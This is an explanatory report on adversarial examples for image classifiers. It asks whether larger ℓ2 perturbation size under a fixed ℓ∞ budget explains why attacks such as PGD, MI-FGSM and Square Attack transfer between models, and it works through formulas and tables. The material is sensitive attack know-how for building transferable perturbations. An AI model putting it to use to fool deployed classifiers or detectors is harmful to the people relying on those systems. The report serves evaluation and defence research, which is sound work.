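# Perturbation size and transferability: does a larger ℓ2 distance at a fixed ℓ∞ budget make adversarial examples transfer better?

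## Transfer attacks, two ways to measure a perturbation, and the question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. Much of the research uses image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. The perturbation is the altered copy minus the original, a grid of small positive and negative numbers, one for every colour value in the picture.

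Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also reported that a fair share of the examples they computed on one network fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on different images. Researchers call this property transferability.

Transferability matters for security because an attacker rarely has access to the target model's internals. The standard way to make an adversarial example uses the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box, and one with little or no knowledge black-box.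 A transfer attack works without access to the target's parameters. The attacker obtains another model for the same task, uses its gradients to make the adversarial example, and then submits that example to the target model.

The attacker computes gradients on one model, called the surrogate, and uses the finished example against another, called the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strict setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the surrogate and sends no queries to the victim while making the example. Transfer attacks are still used against current systems. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) optimises images on surrogate models before testing them on frontier multimodal models, which accept both images and text.

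### How researchers count transfer

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim model misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, write it as

success rate = (number of examples x′ with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of examples),

where f(x′) is the victim model's label for the altered picture and y is the true label. Any wrong label counts. This is the untargeted version of the attack; in the targeted version the victim model has to return one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, a 2026 paper on machine-read ballots, reports the same quantity as one minus the victim model's accuracy.

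Papers apply the formula to different pictures and models, which affects the result. Suppose a victim model mislabels 20% of unaltered pictures. Unless the experimenter removes those pictures, a perturbation of zero appears to transfer 20% of the time. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) avoided this by using only 100 pictures that all five of its models classified correctly. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) drew 1,000 pictures at random, skipped the ones that the surrogate model got wrong, and averaged the error rate over nine victim models. This procedure keeps pictures that the surrogate model gets right but a victim model mislabels even without a perturbation.

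In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow a common convention and average success rates over seven victim models and the surrogate model. They warn that the result is not a pure measure of transfer. If an attack fooled the surrogate model every time and the seven victim models 40% of the time, the average would be 47.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that a well-chosen surrogate model can produce high success rates by itself under a permissive protocol. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the attacks, and the comparisons worth trusting are those within a single experiment.

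### The largest change and the total change

Without some limit on the perturbation the exercise would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda with a bus. The usual limit is on the largest change to any single pixel value. Write the perturbation as a list δ of N numbers, where N is height times width times three colour channels. Its ℓ∞ norm is

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|,

and the ℓ∞ budget, written ε, is the most this may be. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a maximum that applies to each pixel separately, with no limit on how many pixels change. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ε is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 on which image files store colour values, and the test set is 1,000 pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Both choices are common.

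The preference for ℓ∞ goes back at least to 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a sensible classifier should not change its answer if every element of the perturbation is smaller than the precision of the image. Digital images often keep only 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. The argument is good for tiny budgets, but it does not really cover today's standard budget of 16, which is sixteen of the smallest steps an 8-bit image can record. That value rests more on convention than on the original reasoning.

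Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed to the weakness that concerns us here. The ℓ∞ norm does not grow with the number of pixels, while the combined effect of many small changes on a model's output can. To register the total one needs a different length, the ℓ2 norm:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ²), with the sum running over all N pixel values.

This is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ2 size of a perturbation means this number. It has one inconvenience, which is that larger pictures give larger values for the same visible amount of noise. Dividing by the square root of N removes the dependence and gives the root mean square error:

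RMSE = ‖δ‖₂ / √N.

RMSE is an average change per pixel value that weights large changes more heavily than small ones. Researchers have used it since the field began. Szegedy and colleagues measured their perturbations this way in 2013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Liu and colleagues used the 0 to 255 scale and called the measure RMSD. For images of a fixed size, RMSE and ℓ2 size can each be calculated from the other.

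### How far apart the two measures can be

Take any perturbation that uses its full ℓ∞ budget, meaning that at least one pixel value changes by exactly ε. That one value contributes ε² to the sum of squares, so the sum is at least ε². No value changes by more than ε, so the sum is at most Nε². Taking square roots and dividing by √N gives

ε/√N ≤ RMSE ≤ ε.

At the lower end, only one pixel value changes. At the upper end, every pixel value is saturated, meaning it changes by the full budget, up or down. Chen and colleagues introduce their paper with nearly the same contrast, between an attacker who alters a single pixel and one who pushes all pixels to the limit. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm.

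For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, N is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, and √N is about 388. With ε = 16, the RMSE can therefore lie between 0.04 and 16. Chen and colleagues report values of about 7 and about 12 for attacks in common use at this budget, so the gap also occurs in practice. The table converts these values into ℓ2 sizes. Its last column gives the share of pixel values that would have to be saturated to reach each size if all the others stayed untouched.

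| RMSE (0 to 255 scale) | ℓ2 size (0 to 255 scale) | ℓ2 size (0 to 1 scale) | Share saturated, if the rest are untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 16 | 0.06 | one pixel value |
| 7 | 2,716 | 10.7 | 19% |
| 12 | 4,656 | 18.3 | 56% |
| 16 | 6,208 | 24.3 | 100% |

The third column is included because papers use different pixel scales. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, report all distances with pixel values between 0 and 1, which makes them 255 times smaller than distances on the 0 to 255 scale. The largest ℓ2 size also depends on picture size. Some experiments use pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, for which the largest ℓ2 size at ε = 16 is about 8,286, compared with 6,208 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The largest RMSE is 16 in both cases.

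The last column is a simplified illustration, since real perturbations contain many intermediate values. An RMSE of 7 could come from 19% of the values changing by 16, or from nearly all of them changing by about 7 and a handful by 16. RMSE measures the total change but not how it is spread over the image. The limits of the colour range also affect RMSE slightly. A pixel value of 250 can fall by 16 but rise by only 5, so an attack that pushes it upward loses most of the change, and an attack designed to change every value by the full ε can produce an RMSE somewhat below ε.

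Some researchers set their budget directly in ℓ2 and scale it by the same √N. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) allows an ℓ2 size of 10 times the square root of the image dimension in part of its experiments. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) treats γ√N as the ℓ2 counterpart of an ℓ∞ budget of γ. The two budgets are not equivalent. Every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 16 has an ℓ2 size of at most 6,208, but an ℓ2 budget of 6,208 alone would also allow an attacker to change about 590 pixel values by the full 255 and leave the rest unchanged. This report compares perturbations of different ℓ2 sizes under a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

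### Size effect and method effect

Suppose that attacks A and B both respect ε = 16, but A's perturbations have an RMSE of 7 and B's have an RMSE of 12. If B fools the victim model more often, its advantage may come from the larger change to the images, from a better choice of which pixel values to change and in which direction, or from both. The customary conclusion that B is the better method does not separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues proposed that ℓ2 size accounts for much of the difference between attacks.

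Two terms keep the possibilities apart. The size effect is the change in transfer caused by a change in ℓ2 size, with the attack method held the same. The method effect is the difference in transfer between two methods at the same ℓ∞ budget and the same ℓ2 size. Write A(s) and B(s) for the transfer success rates of the two attacks when their perturbations have RMSE s. The advantage that a paper would ordinarily report is B(12) − A(7), and it splits as follows:

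B(12) − A(7) = [A(12) − A(7)] + [B(12) − A(12)].

The first bracket is the size effect, measured on A, and the second is the method effect at RMSE 12. Suppose A succeeds 40% of the time and B 60%, each at its own perturbation size. If A would reach 55% with its perturbations enlarged to RMSE 12, then size accounts for 15 points of the 20-point gap and method for 5. If A would reach 65%, the method effect is negative, and B is the worse method even though it scored higher.

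The split is not unique, however. One could instead shrink B's perturbations to RMSE 7. If B then scored 50%, the method effect at that size would be 10 points, and the size effect, measured on B, would be the other 10. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the two attacks can gain different amounts from extra size. A claim such as "three quarters of the advantage is size" therefore means little without the size used for the comparison. A matched-ℓ2 comparison brings several attacks to the same ℓ2 size under the same ℓ∞ budget and measures the method effect at that one size.

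A(12) is also hard to measure when attack A normally stops at RMSE 7. Multiplying A's perturbations by a constant would break the ℓ∞ budget, because the values already at 16 would exceed it. The experimenter has to enlarge the perturbations some other way, and the resulting attack may not be quite the same method.

Whether B's advantage comes from size or method determines what a defender should repair. If it comes entirely from size, a larger version of A would expose every weakness that B does, and B's images contain more noise for a person or a detector to notice. If it comes from method, B has found perturbations to which the surrogate model and the victim model are both unusually sensitive, and these will remain more harmful than A's at the same ℓ2 size. A defender who only wants to know how often a model fails at ε = 16 can ignore the distinction, since a real attacker may use the whole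 budget. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that had been tested only against weak attacks and were later broken by stronger ones, and knowing what makes an attack strong helps avoid this.

An evaluator who ranks attacks needs it more directly. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvements due to the method, which reveal something about how attacks work, from those due to the settings, which only exploit a gap in the rules. Unequal conditions have led to misleading comparisons in this literature before. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, showed that claims to outperform earlier attacks often fail once the older attack gets the same access and information as the new one. Wang and colleagues likewise found newer methods that did not beat established baselines under a common setting. Their list of neglected problems in evaluation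 includes model weights, file formats and the amount of computation, but not ℓ2 size.

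## Why attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget change the image by different total amounts

Gradient-based attacks with the same ε use different rules to turn the surrogate model's gradient into a change to the image. The rule, together with the size and number of steps, determines the RMSE.

In the formulas, x is the original image and xₜ is the image after t of T steps. The gradient of the surrogate model's loss at xₜ is gₜ, and the step size is α. The function sign(·) replaces every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1.

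### One sign step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g₀).

The sign function discards the magnitude of the gradient. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two gradient values, 0.8 and 0.00000001, which both become 1. A pixel value with almost no influence on the loss therefore changes as much as the most influential one. At ε = 16, every value moves up or down by 16, so the RMSE is 16, the largest this budget allows.

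Only the valid colour range reduces this. After each step, attacks apply a clipping function that returns every value z to the permitted interval around its original value x:

clip(z) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, z)).

Suppose a tenth of an image's pixel values are pure black or pure white, and the gradient pushes half of those outside the valid range. Clipping then leaves 5% of the values unchanged, and the RMSE falls from 16 to about 15.6. For most images, FGSM's RMSE stays close to the maximum.

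### Repeated sign steps partly cancel

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)), with α = ε/T.

A common setting is ten steps of 1.6, which add up to the budget of 16. A pixel value changes by the full 16 only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps. If the gradient is positive six times and negative four times, eight of the steps cancel and the value ends up 3.2 from where it started.

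Gradient signs flip between steps because the loss surface curves. A sign step moves a pixel value by the full α even when the best value is closer than that, so the next gradient can point in the opposite direction. Signs flip especially easily where the gradient is near zero, since a small change elsewhere in the image can reverse them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Take one pixel value and suppose that its gradient is positive with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The number of positive steps minus the number of negative ones has mean T(2p − 1) and variance 4Tp(1 − p), so the root-mean-square change is

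α · √(4Tp(1 − p) + T²(2p − 1)²).

With ten steps of 1.6 this gives:

| Probability of a positive sign | Expected split of the ten steps | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 up, 5 down | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 7 up, 3 down | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 up, 1 down | 13.2 |
| 1 | 10 up | 16 |

If every pixel value behaved like this, the last column would be the RMSE of the whole perturbation. The rows would be almost impossible to tell apart by their ℓ∞ norms. Even in the top row, where the signs are coin flips, a value has a 1 in 512 chance of moving the same way all ten times. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 294 values would therefore reach the full 16, giving the perturbation the same ℓ∞ norm as one from FGSM.

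Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM, usually produces an RMSE of about 7 at ε = 16. In the model above, ten steps of 1.6 give that RMSE when p is about 0.66, meaning roughly one step in three goes against the majority.

Unlike I-FGSM, PGD allows any step size, because clipping enforces the budget, and it normally starts from a randomly perturbed copy of the image. If the attack draws each value of this random perturbation uniformly between −16 and 16, the RMSE is 16/√3, or about 9.2, before the first gradient step. Chen and colleagues' RMSE of 7 is lower, so their runs probably began at or near the original image.

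The assumption that steps are independent is rough. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses the coin-flip version to choose step sizes and calls it "almost certainly quite false", though useful for quick estimates. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 images against a model trained to resist attack. When PGD cannot find an adversarial example, it often settles into a cycle on the edge of the budget. In one such cycle of length two, the cosine between successive sign vectors was about 0.7, which means that about 85% of the signs stayed the same and the same 15% flipped at every step.

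Flips of that kind also reduce the RMSE less than the model implies. With steps of 1.6, a value that alternates between 16 and 14.4 flips constantly but keeps nearly all its change. Flips reduce the RMSE more when they happen early, before a value has moved far.

### Step size and number of steps

Substituting α = ε/T into the formula for one pixel value gives

root-mean-square change = ε · √((2p − 1)² + (1 − (2p − 1)²)/T).

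With T = 1, this equals ε, as in FGSM. As T grows, it falls towards ε·|2p − 1|, because random flips average out and only the consistent part of the movement remains. Dividing the same total distance into more steps therefore makes the perturbation smaller. Taking more steps of the same size makes it larger, because the consistent part moves values to the edge of the budget, where clipping keeps them. The table shows both effects for p = 0.7 and ε = 16.

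| Number of steps | Step size | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 12.7 |
| very many | 1.6 | 14.9 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in step size, and the gap between them is about as large as the one Chen and colleagues report between PGD and its momentum versions. In practice p would change too, because larger steps overshoot more and probably cause more flips, so the table may overstate the gain. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 size of I-FGSM perturbations over the iterations for several step sizes, and found that it rose and fell with the transfer rate.

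A step size that is too small can leave part of the budget unused. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that some standard step sizes kept the perturbation well below its nominal limit. For ℓ∞ attacks on 224×224 images, it recommends a step of ε/(4.36·√T), doubled for safety, where T is the number of steps. At ε = 16 and ten steps, this gives about 2.3, compared with the usual 1.6.

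With larger steps, PGD can come close to the maximum ℓ2 size. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε and kept the one that did the most damage to the model. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attack, at a budget of 8, 31.7% of the pixel values were at the limit after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven. After seven steps, the RMSE was therefore at least 93% of the budget, even if all the other values were zero. Chen and colleagues' PGD reached about 44%. The two experiments also differ in model, dataset and budget, so step size may not explain the whole gap, but knowing that an attack is PGD and knowing its ε is not enough to work out its ℓ2 size.

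*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detectors, also found that the iterative attack produced smaller perturbations. PGD's were on average 21.4% smaller than FGSM's across the budgets tested.

### Momentum keeps the signs steady

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). It takes the sign of a running total of gradients instead of the sign of the latest one:

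mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)).

Here ‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values. The gradients' magnitude varies from step to step, so dividing by this sum puts them all on one scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. It is usually 1, and setting it to 0 gives I-FGSM.

Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −2. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 2, which are all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the value up four times, by 6.4 in total. Each step is the same size in both attacks, so the difference in ℓ2 size comes entirely from the steps no longer cancelling.

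NI-FGSM uses Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at xₜ + αμmₜ, roughly where the accumulated momentum is about to move the image. It then updates the momentum and takes the sign as before. This affects the perturbation's size about as much as ordinary momentum does. Chen and colleagues report an RMSE of about 12 for both MI-PGD and NI-PGD, the PGD versions of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. In the one-pixel model with ten steps of 1.6, that corresponds to a p of about 0.86, up from 0.66 without momentum.

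Other measurements also show larger changes with momentum, though the ratio varies. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, ran both attacks with ten steps of 1.6 on four surrogate models and found that the ℓ2 size with momentum was 2.2 to 2.3 times the size without it. Chen and colleagues' values give a ratio of 1.7. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, measured image distortion by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them. At a budget of 8 and ten steps, it was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 13.0 for PGD, 30.3 for MI-FGSM and 31.6 for NI-FGSM. This distance cannot be converted into an ℓ2 size, but it is also higher for the two attacks that use momentum, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM.

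### Raw gradients and Adam

An attacker can also leave out the sign function and step along the gradient itself:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · gₜ).

Each pixel value now changes in proportion to its effect on the loss. With Han and colleagues' two gradient values, a step size that changes the pixel with the larger gradient by 1.6 changes the other by 0.00000002. The ℓ2 size of the perturbation therefore depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the image.

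Cheng and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its own sign vector, which indicates how evenly the gradient is spread across pixel values. This cosine equals the average absolute gradient value divided by the root-mean-square value. It is 1 if all the values have the same magnitude, about 0.8 if they follow a normal distribution, and close to 0 if one value dominates. For I-FGSM, they found cosines of 0.59 to 0.63 on undefended surrogate models. A gradient with 36% of its values equal in magnitude and the rest zero would have a cosine of 0.6. So the gradient is uneven, but a sizeable minority of the pixel values accounts for most of it.

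Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's low RMSE to uneven attack gradients, which they describe as extremely large in a few pixels and small in most. This explains the low RMSE well when steps use the raw gradient, and the update formula in their paper has no sign function. Standard PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a pixel with a small gradient still moves by a full step. Uneven gradients can then lower the RMSE only indirectly, if the signs of the small gradients keep flipping between steps.

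Yang and colleagues found that after seven steps, 59.1% of the pixel values were at the limit with raw gradients, compared with 86.9% with sign steps. Many of the remaining values had barely changed. Increasing the step size does not fully solve this, because influential values soon reach the limit, where clipping discards any further movement, while the rest are still below it. When they stored the unclipped perturbation between steps and clipped it only to compute gradients and produce the final image, the share at the limit with raw gradients rose to 70.6%.

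Momentum makes clipping more severe. Cheng and colleagues rescaled raw-gradient steps to the ℓ2 length of sign steps. At the tenth step, clipping affected 0.8% of the values without momentum and 15% with it. Accumulated gradients had pushed the influential pixels far past the budget, and clipping removed the excess.

Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, lies between raw gradients and signs. It keeps a running average m of the gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each pixel value by

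α · m/(√v + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient value stays the same from step to step, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 however small the gradient is, and the value takes a full step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, and the steps become short. Tao and colleagues point out that the sign step is the special case in which the scaling uses only the current gradient, since any number divided by its own magnitude is its sign.

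Whether Adam enlarges the perturbation therefore depends on what it replaces. It moves pixels with small gradients much further than raw gradient steps do, but it moves pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign less than sign steps do. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (Zou, Duan and colleagues, 2020) starts from a momentum attack with sign steps that also blurs the gradient and randomly resizes the image. At ε = 16, this attack's mean absolute change was 10.46. Replacing momentum with Adam lowered it to 9.20, replacing the sign with tanh, a smooth function that leaves small inputs nearly unchanged, lowered it to 9.14, and making both replacements lowered it to 7.86. An RMSE is never below the mean absolute change, so the original attack's RMSE was at least 10.46, which is consistent with the value of about 12 for momentum attacks.

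### Square Attack and the typical values

Square Attack (2020) uses no gradients. It searches at random, changing the perturbation inside one square region at a time, submitting the altered picture to the victim model, and keeping the change if it helps the attack. It sets the perturbation values to +ε or −ε, so Chen and colleagues describe every picture it submits as maximally perturbed. Because it takes no small steps that could cancel each other, its RMSE stays close to the maximum from the first query to the last.

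The table lists the typical values that Chen and colleagues report at ε = 16. They report that perturbations from FGSM and Square Attack are 130% larger in ℓ2 norm than PGD's, which is consistent with an RMSE of about 16 for those two attacks.

| Attack | Typical RMSE | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | steps cancel when signs flip |
| MI-PGD | about 12 | accumulated gradients flip less often |
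| NI-PGD | about 12 | the same, with a look ahead |
| FGSM | close to 16 | one full step, nothing to cancel |
| Square Attack | close to 16 | values set directly to the limit |

### When momentum gives the smaller perturbation

Momentum does not always increase ℓ2 size. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues compared seven optimisation methods under a different protocol. They left the sign function out of the update and stopped each attack when the surrogate model's loss reached a fixed value, rather than after a fixed number of steps. Adam and two related methods had the largest RMSE, followed by plain gradient descent, while momentum and Nesterov momentum had the smallest. The trend was the same on all four surrogate models.

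The stopping rule probably accounts for the reversal. Chen and colleagues note that momentum converges faster and oscillates less. If an attack stops at a fixed loss, a more direct path reaches that loss with less total change to the image. Plain gradient descent takes detours, and some of the changes they make remain in the image. If an attack instead always takes ten sign steps, a straighter path ends further from the original image.

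Stopping at the first success can have an even stronger effect. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier. If the attack starts from the original picture, three such steps can change each pixel value by at most 75% of the budget. The standard versions of PGD in the software libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and ART run every step without checking for success, so they can produce a larger perturbation than code that stops early, even with the same ε and step size.

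## How size and direction together change the victim model's loss

At ε = 16, commonly used attacks produce RMSEs from about 7 to nearly 16. How much the extra change harms a victim model also depends on the direction of that change. A first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear in the pixel values, shows how size and direction combine.

### Size, gradient and alignment

Let L be the victim model's loss and v its gradient at the original picture x. For a small perturbation δ,

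L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ δ · v = δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + …, with the sum running over all N pixel values.

Each pixel value contributes its change times the rate at which the loss rises with that value. A dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them, so

change in loss ≈ ‖δ‖₂ × ‖v‖₂ × cos θ.

The three factors are the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, the length (norm) of the victim model's gradient, and the alignment. An alignment of 1 means the perturbation points in the direction that raises the victim's loss fastest. At 0 the perturbation has no first-order effect, and below 0 it lowers the loss.

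‖v‖₂ is the same for any two attacks on the same picture and victim model, so we can compare the attacks using only RMSE times alignment. The alignments in this table are invented.

| Attack | RMSE | Alignment | RMSE × alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| B | 7 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 7 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Attack A beats B because it is larger, even though B points in a slightly better direction. C is much smaller than A but beats it because its direction is better. To match A, an attack with an RMSE of 7 needs an alignment of about 0.069, which is 71% higher than A's.

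Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) gave the standard formal account in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They define an attack's transferability as the victim model's loss on the finished example, then approximate that loss linearly. If an attacker limited to an ℓ2 size of r follows the surrogate model's gradient g, the perturbation is r · g/‖g‖₂, and the victim's loss rises by r‖v‖₂ times the cosine between g and the victim's gradient v. An attacker with full access to the victim would follow v and raise the loss by r‖v‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the full-access increase that the transfer attack achieves.

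That cosine equals the alignment only if the perturbation is a multiple of g. Sign steps, momentum and clipping turn the perturbation away from g, so two attacks on the same surrogate model can have different alignments with the same victim.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten eights and nines with support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks. Model pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer error to full-access error, and the correlation was statistically significant. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, so differences in size probably had little effect on this result. They also found that heavily regularised victim models, which learn smoother functions, had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than lightly regularised models of the same type. Comparing gradient norms across model types was not informative.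 These models were small, however, and their losses curve much less than those of modern image classifiers.

### The best perturbation under each limit

For an attacker who knows the surrogate's gradient g, the perturbation δ that maximizes g · δ depends on which norm is limited.

When the only constraint is an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each term gᵢδᵢ can be maximised separately by setting δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which is the FGSM step. This raises the surrogate's loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values.

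If the only constraint is an ℓ2 limit r, a perturbation δ of length r gives a gain of r‖g‖₂ times the cosine between δ and the gradient g. The gain is largest, at r‖g‖₂, when the cosine is 1, so the best perturbation is the scaled gradient δ = r · g/‖g‖₂.

With both limits, the best perturbation is a scaled gradient clipped at ±ε. To see why, attach a price λ to squared length and maximise

gᵢδᵢ − (λ/2)δᵢ²

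for each pixel value. Without the ℓ∞ budget the maximum lies at δᵢ = gᵢ/λ. If that value falls outside the budget, the best allowed value is the nearest limit, so

δᵢ = min(ε, max(−ε, gᵢ/λ)).

Lowering λ enlarges the perturbation, and the right λ makes its ℓ2 size equal to r. If r is small enough, no values need clipping, and the perturbation is the gradient scaled to size r. As r approaches ε√N, more values reach ±ε, until the perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient.

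Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the counterpart of this result for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that moves an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. That perturbation is also a scaled gradient clipped at the pixel limits. Cheng and colleagues' fast gradient non-sign method and the attack in Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) both apply this form to each attack step.

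A picture with four pixel values shows the trade-off. Let g = (8, 4, 2, 1) and ε = 16.

| Perturbation | RMSE | Alignment with g | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 8, 4, 2) | 9.2 | 1.00 | 170 |
| (16, 16, 8, 4) | 12.2 | 0.95 | 212 |
| (16, 16, 16, 8) | 14.4 | 0.87 | 232 |
| (16, 16, 16, 16) | 16 | 0.81 | 240 |

Each row is the best perturbation for its size. Alignment falls from row to row, but the gain still rises because pixels still below the limit can always add to it. The increases get smaller because the most influential pixels reach the limit first. Direction also matters at a fixed size. Changing all four values by 12.2 gives the same RMSE as the second row but a gain of only 182.

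### The angle between a gradient and its signs

The alignment in the last row is the cosine between g and its own sign vector, the measure of how evenly a gradient is spread. In terms of norms,

cos(g, sign(g)) = ‖g‖₁ / (√N · ‖g‖₂).

For normally distributed (Gaussian) gradients, the cosine of about 0.80 is √(2/π), which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The cosines of 0.59 to 0.63 that Cheng and colleagues measured correspond to angles of 51 to 54 degrees. A sign step therefore has the largest ℓ2 size that the budget allows, but its alignment with the surrogate's gradient is between a fifth and two fifths lower than that of a step along the gradient itself.

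For a large picture with Gaussian gradient values, the best perturbations at ε = 16 are as follows.

| RMSE | Share of values at the limit | Alignment with g | RMSE × alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 38% | 0.94 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 100% | 0.80 | 12.8 |

Growing from 7 to 12 raises the gain by about 61%, nearly in proportion to size. Growing from 12 to 16 adds only 13%.

These are gains on the surrogate model. To estimate the gains on the victim, we need an assumption about its gradient. The simplest is that it has a cosine of 0.05 with g and is otherwise random and unrelated to g. The alignments with the victim are then 0.05 times those in the table, or about 0.050, 0.047 and 0.040, and the gains stay in the same order. So under the linear approximation, an attacker who chooses the best perturbation for each size always does better with a larger one at the same ε.

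An alignment of 0.04 reflects very little agreement between the models. Let s be the share of the victim's total absolute gradient that falls on pixel values where the surrogate's sign matches the victim's. The alignment of a full sign step is (2s − 1) times the cosine between the victim's gradient and the sign of that gradient. If that cosine is 0.8, the alignment is zero when s is 50%, as expected from random signs, 0.04 when s is 52.5%, and 0.08 when s is 55%. A small improvement in sign agreement can therefore raise the victim's loss as much as a large increase in RMSE.

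### Why random noise needs a far larger size

When the number of dimensions N is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/N, so the cosine is typically about 1/√N in magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical magnitude is 0.0026. Even at an RMSE of 16, random noise typically has an RMSE × alignment of 0.04 in magnitude, less than a tenth of attack A's 0.48.

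The same factor applies to the distance needed to cross a decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes. Let the margin be the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If both scores are linear, the shortest ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. In another direction, the distance is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For a random direction, this makes it about √N times as long.

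Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended it to nonlinear ones with sufficiently flat boundaries. For the ImageNet classifiers they studied, √N is about 400. If an adversarial perturbation with an RMSE of 0.05 is just large enough to change the label, random noise would need an RMSE of roughly 20 to do the same, which is more than an ℓ∞ budget of 16 allows.

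Fawzi and colleagues also considered perturbations that are mostly random. They restricted the perturbation to a random subspace with m of the N dimensions and looked for the smallest one that succeeds. Its size is about √(N/m) times that of the smallest unrestricted perturbation, so an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs about ten times the distance. They checked this on four networks of the time, including the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, and the measured distances exceeded the prediction by at most 10% on average. Their curvature condition becomes stricter as m shrinks, so it requires the flattest boundary for pure noise.

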